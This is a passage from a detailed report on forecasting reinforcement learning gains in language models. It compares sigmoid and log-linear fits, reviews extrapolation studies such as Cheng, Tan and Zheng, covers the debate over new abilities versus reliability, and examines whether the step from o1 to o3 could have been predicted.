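The opposite mistake is to take a temporary plateau for the ceiling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run whose accuracy had apparently levelled off at 0.300. When the researchers restarted it from that point with a constant learning rate (the size of each update), accuracy rose to 0.408 after 2,000 more steps. A ceiling estimated from the plateau would have been more than ten points too low, although the restart may have changed the learning-rate schedule, which would make it a small change of recipe.

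Even a visible bend in the data isn't enough to determine which formula to use. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studies how AI agents improve as they work in realistic environments, found that several S-shaped curves fitted its data almost equally well. It chose the sigmoid because it matched the paper's account of learning, in which progress depends on both what the agent has already unlocked and what remains. The paper acknowledges that the data didn't rule out the other curves. Beyond the data, S-curves that fit about equally well can still approach their ceilings at different speeds.

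### A contest between the two laws

The repeat test by Cheng and colleagues also compared the two laws. It extended a mathematics-only run and a mixed run from step 200 to step 350. The mixed run used the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The five public benchmarks were MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, LiveCodeBench, and a planning test called ACPBench.

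At step 200, the two laws fit about equally well. For the mathematics-only run on the 2024 AIME papers, the sigmoid accounted for 98.1% of the variation in scores and the line for 98.2%. The sigmoid fit slightly better on the other four benchmarks, which is unsurprising because it has an extra parameter. Yet the later scores in this run stayed closer to the line.

The fitted numbers for AIME show how much was at stake:

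| Training data | Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling of fitted sigmoid | Gain per doubling on fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 3.9 points |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 2.7 points |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 6.6 points |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 35.8% | 3.3 points |

On the 2024 papers, the sigmoid fits predicted little further improvement for either run. This was roughly right for the mixed run, which levelled off on AIME, MATH500 and the planning test while the fitted line increasingly overestimated its scores, but too pessimistic for the mathematics-only run. Both runs used the same starting model and algorithm, and a forecaster at step 200 could not have told from the fits which one was about to flatten.

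The evidence is thin, since it comes from one run on each set of problems and the AIME scores are noisy, but it shows that a close fit is a poor reason to trust a curve's ceiling. On MATH500, the sigmoid fitted to the mathematics-only run had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed.

Both laws did worse on coding and planning than on mathematics. Averaging the five benchmarks cancels some of the noise, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a smooth average doesn't make each benchmark predictable. They also write that longer-range forecasts need separate validation.

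### A theory of why both laws fit

Cheng and colleagues attribute the success of both formulas to a change in how the model chooses its approach to a problem. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from the original model with 16 from the mathematics-trained one, using another language model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the use of binary search rose from half of the answers to all 16. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

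Their mathematical model has two stages. The language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then writes an answer using it. If p is the probability of picking a strategy that works, training raises p at a rate

dp/dC ∝ [p(1 − p)]²

where C is the elapsed training time, standing in for compute. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because the model learns from the contrast between attempts that work and attempts that don't, and there is little contrast when nearly all attempts are of one kind. The other arises because a given shift in the model's preferences changes p most when p is near one half. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Towards the end, 1 − p shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/C, which is also how the invented run with B = 1 closes in on its ceiling.

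A sigmoid and a straight line in log C both approximate the exact solution over a limited range. If p goes from a to b over the fitted interval, the error of each approximation is at most of order (b − a)², so halving the range of p cuts the error bound to about a quarter. The main text gives error bounds below 1% for ranges up to 30 percentage points wide. In a less favourable case in the appendix, where p rises from 65% to 95%, the bound is 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the line.

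The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The model trains on a single problem, with a vanishingly small penalty for drifting from its starting point.
- It has stopped getting better at carrying out strategies, so only its choice among them changes.
- At that point, the strategies that work are all equally likely, and so are those that don't.
- Every benchmark problem resembles the training problem enough for the change in preferences to help.

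The analysis also assumes plain gradient updates, whereas the experiments used GRPO, which rescales rewards. The theory is therefore more a plausible explanation of the curve's shape than a description of real training.

More importantly for forecasting, the theorems apply only inside the interval where the curve is fitted. They explain why both laws often match the data, but give no reason to prefer either law outside that interval. The A in the theorem is a value that makes the approximation work, and it need not equal the pass rate the run would eventually reach.

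### Straight lines from Meta and Microsoft

Large developers have published log-linear curves too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the April announcement of a new reasoning model, describes the gains from reinforcement learning as smooth and predictable. Its plots show that pass@1 and pass@16 (the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts) grow log-linearly with training steps on the training problems. A separate plot shows accuracy also rising on a held-out evaluation set.

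Meta disclosed far less than an outsider would need to check a forecast. The text gives no total compute, no slope, and no prediction made early in the run and compared with later results. The claim of predictability therefore seems to mean that the finished curve was smooth. That is useful to know because large reinforcement learning runs often become unstable, but it doesn't test extrapolation.

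Training steps are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, the logarithm of GPU-hours rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of steps, so a curve that was straight when plotted against log steps stayed nearly straight against log GPU-hours. The length of Muse Spark's answers changed less steadily. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again. A curve that is straight against steps might therefore bend when plotted against compute.

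Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear gains over thousands of steps, with curves for AIME 2025, a hard portion of LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified. Because these are public benchmarks, the result is more relevant than scores on training problems. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so its score on that test can rise by at most three more points.

Some studies use the term "log-linear" for other relationships. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that accuracy in competitive programming rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens. It suggests extending such lines from early in training to compare recipes, but treats the trend as a regularity of its own setup, not a universal law. Because developers can set the amount of compute but only influence answer length, forecasting accuracy from this trend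 also requires forecasting answer length. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan et al.) plots the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of compute, so a straight line on its axes represents a power law.

### How far ahead researchers have tested

Most published tests on language models reach two to three times the compute used for the fit. The furthest extrapolation in a reinforcement learning test from 2026 appears to be in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained small neural networks to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. To forecast how a recipe scales up, they fitted a log-linear law to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 floating-point operations and checked it at 10 and 100 times the largest of these.

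They predicted a version of the Elo rating. They had every pair of trained agents play the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and turned the win rates into ratings. At 10 times the compute, the forecast was about 41 rating points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 100 times the compute, it was about 80 points too high in both. The forecast was still useful at that scale, since an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one only about 61% of the time.

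However, the line showed signs of beginning to fail. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, the Craftax agents built to the predicted size gained 123 rating points, while the law predicted 224. Forecasts of the average game score were much worse than forecasts of the rating, and in Craftax the log-linear law did not fit even the scores it was based on. This matters because results on reasoning benchmarks are given as scores, not ratings. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, and that percentage could not have been derived from a rating forecast.

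In Craftax, a smaller model also overtook a larger one over part of the compute range, then fell behind again. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were losing their skill at fighting enemies as they learned the more rewarding skill of entering the dungeon. They doubt that a single scaling law applies to every reinforcement learning environment.

Pretraining loss can be predicted much more precisely when extrapolating a similar distance. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle physics models and then trained five larger ones, using up to 113 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the predictions.

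| Test | Kind of forecast | Quantity predicted | Extrapolation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, last 30% of the run removed | Extending a run | Training problems solved at least once | About 1.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Extending a run | Public benchmark scores | Nearly 2 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | Extending a run | Pass rate on held-out problems | 2 |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | Extending a run | Pass rate on held-out problems | 2.8 |
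| Zheng and colleagues | Scaling up a recipe | Ratings of game-playing agents | 10 and 100 |
| *Predict before you train* | Scaling up a recipe | Pretraining loss | Up to 113 |
| GPT-4's coding score | Scaling up a recipe | Pass rate on short programs | At least 1,000 |

Developers of leading models need forecasts that reach further beyond the data than those tested on reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3. In the invented example, where the data end at 8,000 hours, the sigmoid and the line differ by 1 point at twice that compute, 8 points at ten times and 23 points at a hundred times. A successful test at twice the compute is therefore weak evidence about which curve will hold at ten times.

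Error in the fitted slope is a smaller problem than choosing the wrong law, which makes the forecast error several times as large. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses synthetic data to illustrate how uncertainty in a fitted exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance beyond the data. If the slope of the invented line were wrong by a tenth, the forecast would be off by 0.5 points at twice the compute, 1.7 at ten times and 3.3 at a hundred times, assuming the law itself is correct.

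None of this shows that a tenfold forecast would fail, and it might be fairly safe for a run that has clearly levelled off. The sigmoid fitted to Khatri and colleagues' longest run leaves less than 5 points to gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, so a forecast for a run ten times as long should not be far off unless training breaks down or the plateau turns out to be temporary.

But a developer has little reason to extend a run tenfold after it has levelled off, and is more likely to change the batch size, the problems or the starting model. Such changes can make a forecast wrong. In the Meta study, extending the standard run's curve about sixfold, to the length of the longest run, would have given a ceiling 3.5 points too low, because the longest run used a larger batch.

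## How the starting model affects the gains from reinforcement learning

A new starting model begins at a different pass rate, improves at a different speed and levels off at a different pass rate, so a forecaster can't reuse the curve fitted to the old model. Forecasting how a recipe scales up therefore requires a predictor that can be measured before the new run begins. Two studies from July 2026 attempted this, one using the starting model's pretraining loss and the other its number of parameters.

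### Predicting from pretraining loss

Pretraining language models dozens of times is too expensive for most researchers, so Shen, Li and colleagues used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They first trained models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic reasoning traces, which list several possible continuations before choosing one, and trained them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The pretrained models ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and the main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning at four sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters.

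The group fitted a log-linear law to each run and looked for a way to predict its height and slope. The result was a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·log10(C/Cref)

R is the pass rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and C is the reinforcement learning compute. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. Cref is a reference level of 10^20 floating-point operations, near the top of the range the group tested. The function f gives the pass rate at Cref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

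The fitted height was f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85·e^(−12.85L). By this formula, a model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 would reach a pass rate of about 24% at the reference compute, and one with a loss of 0.45 would reach 43%. The curve accounted for 98% of the variation in height between runs. A similar curve accounted for only 70% of the variation in pass rates before reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss was a better predictor of pass rates after training than before it.

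The slope was harder to predict. It rose with the logarithm of both T and N, but more strongly with T. Multiplying the pretraining tokens by ten added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This relationship did not hold on the easiest puzzles, because the strongest models were already levelling off. A shallow slope can therefore mean either that the starting model is weak or that the test is too easy for it.

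The ceiling also varied among the 20-million-parameter models, which had the same architecture and reinforcement learning recipe and differed only in how much pretraining they had received. The ten ceilings fitted to these models ranged from 12% to 47%, so using one model's ceiling to predict another's could have produced an error of 35 percentage points.

To test how well the law forecasts results, Shen and colleagues removed all the runs of one model size at a time, refitted everything and predicted the missing runs. The typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter models. The last figure matters most because only that test involved predicting a model larger than any in the fit, by a factor of more than three. In a separate test, they removed one run at a time. The typical error was 1.9 points when they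 also had to predict the pretraining loss and 1.0 when they used the measured loss, which a developer will usually have before starting reinforcement learning.

The joint law can also suggest how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the allocations predicted to be best, the share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. With a small budget, starting reinforcement learning early did not make up for a poorly pretrained model. With a larger budget, further pretraining brought smaller returns, so it was better to use a larger share of the compute for reinforcement learning. The predicted pass rate changed little near the optimum, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

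The percentages themselves probably don't carry over to language models. The chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world, and each puzzle has one designated solution that a program can check exactly. Pretraining loss also falls much faster with additional data in chess than in language. The group therefore presents its numbers as a description of a controlled setting.

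A smaller experiment suggests that the general pattern carries over. The group pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text, and took 14 versions trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. After identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the versions with lower pretraining loss again had higher pass rates on 500 held-out problems, and those with more pretraining improved faster. However, the experiment used only one model size and did not test a forecast for a larger model.

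### Predicting from the number of parameters

Developers often release a family of models that share a design and differ in size, which allows a more direct approach. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the failure rate F, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems, and fitted a power law:

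log F = −k(N)·log C + E(N)

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Here k measures how efficiently a model of size N learns, because each doubling of compute multiplies its failure rate by 2^(−k). E sets the height of the line. Kmax is the efficiency that an infinitely large model would approach, and N0 is the size at which a model has half of it. Using only the base models up to 32 billion parameters, the group obtained Kmax = 0.152 and N0 = 17.4 billion. Putting these values into the formula gives the following efficiencies:

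| Parameters | k | Relative fall in failure rate per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 0.3% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 3.0% |
| 14 billion | 0.068 | 4.6% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 6.6% |
| 72 billion (predicted) | 0.122 | 8.1% |
| Unlimited | 0.152 | 10.0% |

Larger models learn more efficiently, but the advantage shrinks as size increases. A 72-billion-parameter model needs more compute per training step than a 32-billion-parameter one, and early in training the smaller model was ahead for the same compute. The larger model finished ahead, at 60.7% against 54.0%. Models don't always rank in order of size in other settings, as Zheng and colleagues found in Craftax.

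Tan and colleagues report that their forecasts for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched its training, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.994 to 0.995. They don't give the forecasts' error in percentage points, but they also fitted the law to each model's early training, which allows a rough check. The constants from that fit imply a k of 0.114 for the largest base model instead of 0.122. For a model that fails half the problems, forecasts using the two values differ by less than 1 percentage point after a tenfold increase in compute.

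A developer needs to forecast the model's starting pass rate as well as the slope. The paper gives a formula for k but none for E, so the smaller models can indicate how fast the largest one will improve but not its starting pass rate. An alternative S-shaped formula in the appendix has the same limitation, and the group had to fit two of its constants to the 72-billion-parameter model's own results. The chess study suggests that pretraining loss might predict the starting pass rate.

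The constants also apply to only one model family. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters about as well, but the fitted efficiency of the largest Llama was roughly 25–35% below that of the comparable Qwen model. A forecaster could use the same formula for a new family, but would have to train several of its smaller models to find the constants. The law does not cover other subjects either. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, barely changed scores in programming and science, and made some of the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

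### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities to a starting model or only makes it more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally. The answer affects how predictable the gains are. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, a developer could estimate an upper limit on the gains by sampling the starting model many times and counting the problems it solves at least once. That limit doesn't hold if reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

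The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with p = 1% therefore adds very little to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was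 about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

The group also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 held-out problems from the same source:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
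| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A 7-billion-parameter model became much more reliable after reinforcement learning, but the range of problems it could solve narrowed. On the 2024 AIME papers, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Lucky guesses make the AIME result harder to interpret. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, and the group's curves use up to 1,024 attempts per problem. That many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. The group therefore removed the problems that looked easy to guess and, for the hardest remaining ones, read the solutions that reached the right answer. The starting model had sound reasoning on five problems and the trained model on four, which is too small a difference to support a firm conclusion. The programming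 results showed the same pattern and are stronger evidence, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

Even if the starting model's pass@256 were a true upper limit, it would be a loose one. In the table, it would allow a held-out pass rate of up to 69%, but after 450 steps the model had reached 28% and was gaining slowly. All six reinforcement learning algorithms the group tried on these problems stopped more than 40 points below the limit. The limit would rule out some very optimistic forecasts but not show where a run will level off.

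Changing the starting model was more effective than reinforcement learning at widening the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, reports that fine-tuning a smaller model on the trained large model's solutions matched or beat prolonged reinforcement learning on the smaller model.

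The runs in the Yue study were fairly short, and the study left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the range of problems it could solve at the start. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that it can. As Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe summarise the claim in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), prolonged reinforcement learning makes some problems solvable that the base model fails even after extensive sampling.

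### Why both sides can be right

With an ordinary language model, nobody knows exactly which skills pretraining has covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They accepted an answer only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

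On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue's group would expect. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. The largest improvement was 42%. Training on problems that were far too hard did not have this effect.

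Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps tested tasks that pretraining covers to different degrees. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming well, so reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable there. The studies that found new abilities used less familiar tasks. Reinforcement learning still needs some basis in pretraining. When the group put the same arithmetic in a different kind of story, reinforcement learning failed if stories of that kind made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked well at 1%. *Ring-Zero* likewise states that reinforcement learning cannot invent mathematical concepts missing from pretraining.

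Abdulsalam and colleagues give a clear example of a model going beyond its starting range. They pretrained a model on a made-up language with known rewriting rules. For example, a rule might replace "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens on harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rules in one step. Its pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

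The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easier levels. The group obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. The correct move became the model's first choice during reinforcement learning. Because the good and bad changes partly cancelled out, pass@1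 rose clearly while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

Most of this evidence for new abilities comes from small models and artificial tasks, which is hard to avoid because these are the settings where researchers can know what a model has already seen. The evidence does show that a starting model's pass@k is not a firm limit, but the results from Yue's group suggest that it is still a reasonable one for a short run on familiar kinds of problems.

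### Problems the model almost never solves

GRPO needs at least one success in a group before it can learn from a hard problem. With groups of 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, the chance of that falls quickly as problems get harder:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model would have to return to the problem about 63 times on average before it had anything to learn from. The reward is zero for most of that time, whether the model is about to make progress or will never solve the problem.

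Even after the first successes, progress can be hard to see. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, a small success rate p grows at a rate roughly proportional to p². A success rate that starts at 0.1% is only about 0.2% halfway through the time it needs to reach 50%. It is about 1% after nine tenths of that time, so nearly all of the improvement comes in the last tenth. Starting at 0.01% makes the process take roughly ten times as long. These figures assume that the model trains on one problem alone. Skills learned on easier problems can shorten this time, but the timing then also depends on when the model learns those skills.

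The rewriting experiment shows that early results can be misleading. Shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training iterations and did not outnumber single-rule steps until about 12,500. Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then stalled, while reinforcement learning kept improving and overtook it. A comparison early in training would therefore have favored the weaker method. Reinforcement learning's eventual lead was largest on the hardest problems.

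Longer answers don't reliably predict progress either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that trained a model on one problem at a time. Problems of medium difficulty reinforced useful steps such as substituting and simplifying. Hard problems also made the model write more, but the extra text was mostly filler that resembled reasoning.

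An average pass rate can hide differences between problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of the held-out problems some of the time and almost never solves the other 40%. Early in the run, all of the visible gains come from the first group, and a sigmoid fitted to them might put the ceiling near 60%. Even an excellent fit could give no information about the remaining problems. If the model later begins to solve some of them, the pass rate will exceed the predicted ceiling even though the recipe hasn't changed.

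A forecaster can reduce this risk by sorting the problems by how often the starting model solves them, and extrapolating only for those with a measurable success rate. OpenAI did something similar when it left the 15 hardest problems out of its GPT-4 forecast. Sorting takes many attempts when successes are rare. At a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement during training and adding problems as they become solvable. This is probably good for the model, but it changes the recipe, so a curve fitted beforehand would no longer apply.

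## Whether the step from o1 to o3 could have been forecast

The best-known public attempt to scale up a reasoning recipe is OpenAI's step from o1 to o3. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, announced o3 that December and released it in April 2025. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT, but the two models are still a useful test of forecasting because OpenAI published scaling charts with o1 and then used about ten times as much training compute for o3. We can now work out what an outsider could have predicted from those charts.

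### Two charts without numbers

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's pass rate on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis in two charts, one for training compute and one for test-time compute. In both, the points rose along a roughly straight line, and OpenAI described the improvement as smooth.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its charts. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, recognised the test-time trend as log-linear and reported that many people were asking "how far does this scale?" Readers could predict from the charts that more compute would raise the score, but they couldn't tell how far the trend would go, because they didn't know how much compute each point represented or how much OpenAI would use next. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that a logarithmic axis makes the progress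 look better than it is, because each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord later estimated the scale missing from OpenAI's charts. Each axis covered almost exactly a hundredfold range, and a version of the charts that OpenAI labelled in 2025 confirmed this. Over that range, training compute raised the pass rate from about 33% to 66%, while test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. A tenfold increase therefore added about 16 percentage points for training compute and 30 for test-time compute.

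The finished o1 had a pass rate of 74.4% on the 2024 AIME papers. If an outsider in 2024 had known these slopes and that the next model would get ten times the training compute, extending the straight line would have given a forecast of about 91%. A sigmoid running from 0% to 100% would have given about 85%. On the training chart, the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, so the sigmoid forecast doubles o1's odds.

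OpenAI released a second training chart with o3, which extended the curve by another factor of ten in compute. Ord reads its final point as about 88%, between the two forecasts. That chart used a different version of AIME, so the match is not a clean test, but the slope did persist. From the earliest o1 point to the last o3 point, the pass rate rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

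### The scores and the budgets behind them

The scores that drew public attention in December were harder to compare with o1's because OpenAI disclosed only part of how it obtained them.

| Benchmark | o1 | o3 as announced, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 74.4% with one attempt, 83.3% by a vote over 64 (2024 papers) | 96.7%, probably by a vote over an undisclosed number of attempts (2024 papers) | About 88% at the end of the training chart (a different version) |
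| SWE-bench Verified | At most 48.9% | 71.7%, attempts undisclosed | 69.1% |
| FrontierMath | Under 2% | Over 25% with very high test-time compute | About 10% in Epoch AI's test |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 32% at high reasoning effort | 75.7% with 6 attempts per task, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |

The December AIME figures come from the launch charts that Willison (2024) recorded in *Live blog* during OpenAI's presentation. The charts show 83.3% for o1 and 56.7% for its early version, o1-preview. Both match the scores OpenAI published in September for the most common answer among 64 attempts, so the 96.7% for o3 is likely also based on the most common answer among multiple attempts. That score corresponds to 29 of the 30 problems, compared with 25 for o1.

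The SWE-bench Verified score for the announced o3 comes from Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), and the score for the released model comes from a later OpenAI chart. The upper limit for o1 is inferred from a January 2025 statement. OpenAI (2025) called o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that scored 48.9%, its best released model on this test when o1 was already available, which implies that o1 scored no higher. OpenAI also ran its 2025 tests on only 477 of the 500 tasks, because its systems could not run the other 23. Counting those 23 as failures would lower the released o3's score from 69.1% to about 66%.

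### Why the released model scored differently

The o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different model from the one it had demonstrated in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The December model handled only text, had more test-time compute available, and had trained on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. For the April model, OpenAI added image input, tuned the model for chat and other products, and did not train it directly on these puzzles.

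On ARC-AGI-1, the released model scored 53% at medium effort, well below the 75.7% that the December model scored at its cheaper setting. At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. Both the training data and the test-time compute had changed, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop each caused.

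BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, attributing o3's December FrontierMath score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI measured about 10% in April and suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software around the model), more test-time compute or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have tested on an earlier version with 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. But OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, which suggests that most of the gap between the two scores already existed between two ways of running the December model, before OpenAI made any changes for the release.

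The score on SWE-bench Verified fell by less than 3 points. The changes before release therefore affected benchmarks very differently, and a forecaster who had predicted the December scores exactly would still have been wrong about some of the April scores.

### One trained model, several scores

A developer can increase test-time compute by letting the model reason for longer, by running it several times, or both. With several runs, the final answer can be the most common one or the one that a separate scoring model ranks highest.

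Voting works well when the model's mistakes are scattered. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over dozens of wrong ones, a vote over 64 attempts will almost always be correct. If it gives one particular wrong answer half the time, the vote will usually be wrong, and more attempts make that more likely. The benefit of voting depends on the model and the problems, and it stops growing when the only problems left are those where the model favors one wrong answer.

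The following scores show how far the same model can move without any further training:

| Model and benchmark | How OpenAI or ARC Prize ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 on AIME 2024 | One attempt | 74.4% |
| o1 on AIME 2024 | Vote over 64 attempts | 83.3% |
| o1 on AIME 2024 | Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a scoring model | 93% |
| December o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 6 attempts per task | 75.7% |
| December o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% |
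| o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified | Open-source Agentless scaffold | 39% |
| o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified | Setup in OpenAI's main chart | 48.9% |
| o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's internal tools | 61% |

These differences are big enough to create or hide a jump between generations. On AIME, o3's announced 96.7% is 22 points above o1's single-attempt score, 13 points above o1's score by vote and less than 4 points above o1's best score with 1,000 attempts. The comparison with the vote is probably the fairest, although the number of attempts behind o3's score is unknown. Earlier models had scored about 2% on FrontierMath, so o3's gain there was about 8 points or about 23, depending on which o3 result is used.

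Unequal resources can also make a better model look worse. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored over 32% on FrontierMath when it could use a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 10% for the released o3. The two tests gave the models different resources, so these scores don't show that o3, the larger model, was far weaker.

The return on test-time compute also varies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the December o3 used 33.5 million tokens on the 100 tasks in its lower-compute setting and 5.7 billion in its higher-compute setting. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so all the extra compute went to more attempts. Increasing compute 172-fold added 11.8 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase, compared with 30 on o1's AIME chart. The tasks were different and the model had already solved most of them, but a forecaster who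 applied the AIME slope to this benchmark would have greatly overestimated the gain.

A model's score in a programming competition can depend heavily on which of its attempts are submitted. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where each contestant could submit 50 solutions per problem. The model generated many candidates and used test cases and a scoring model to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362 points without any selection method, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

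### Separating training from test-time compute

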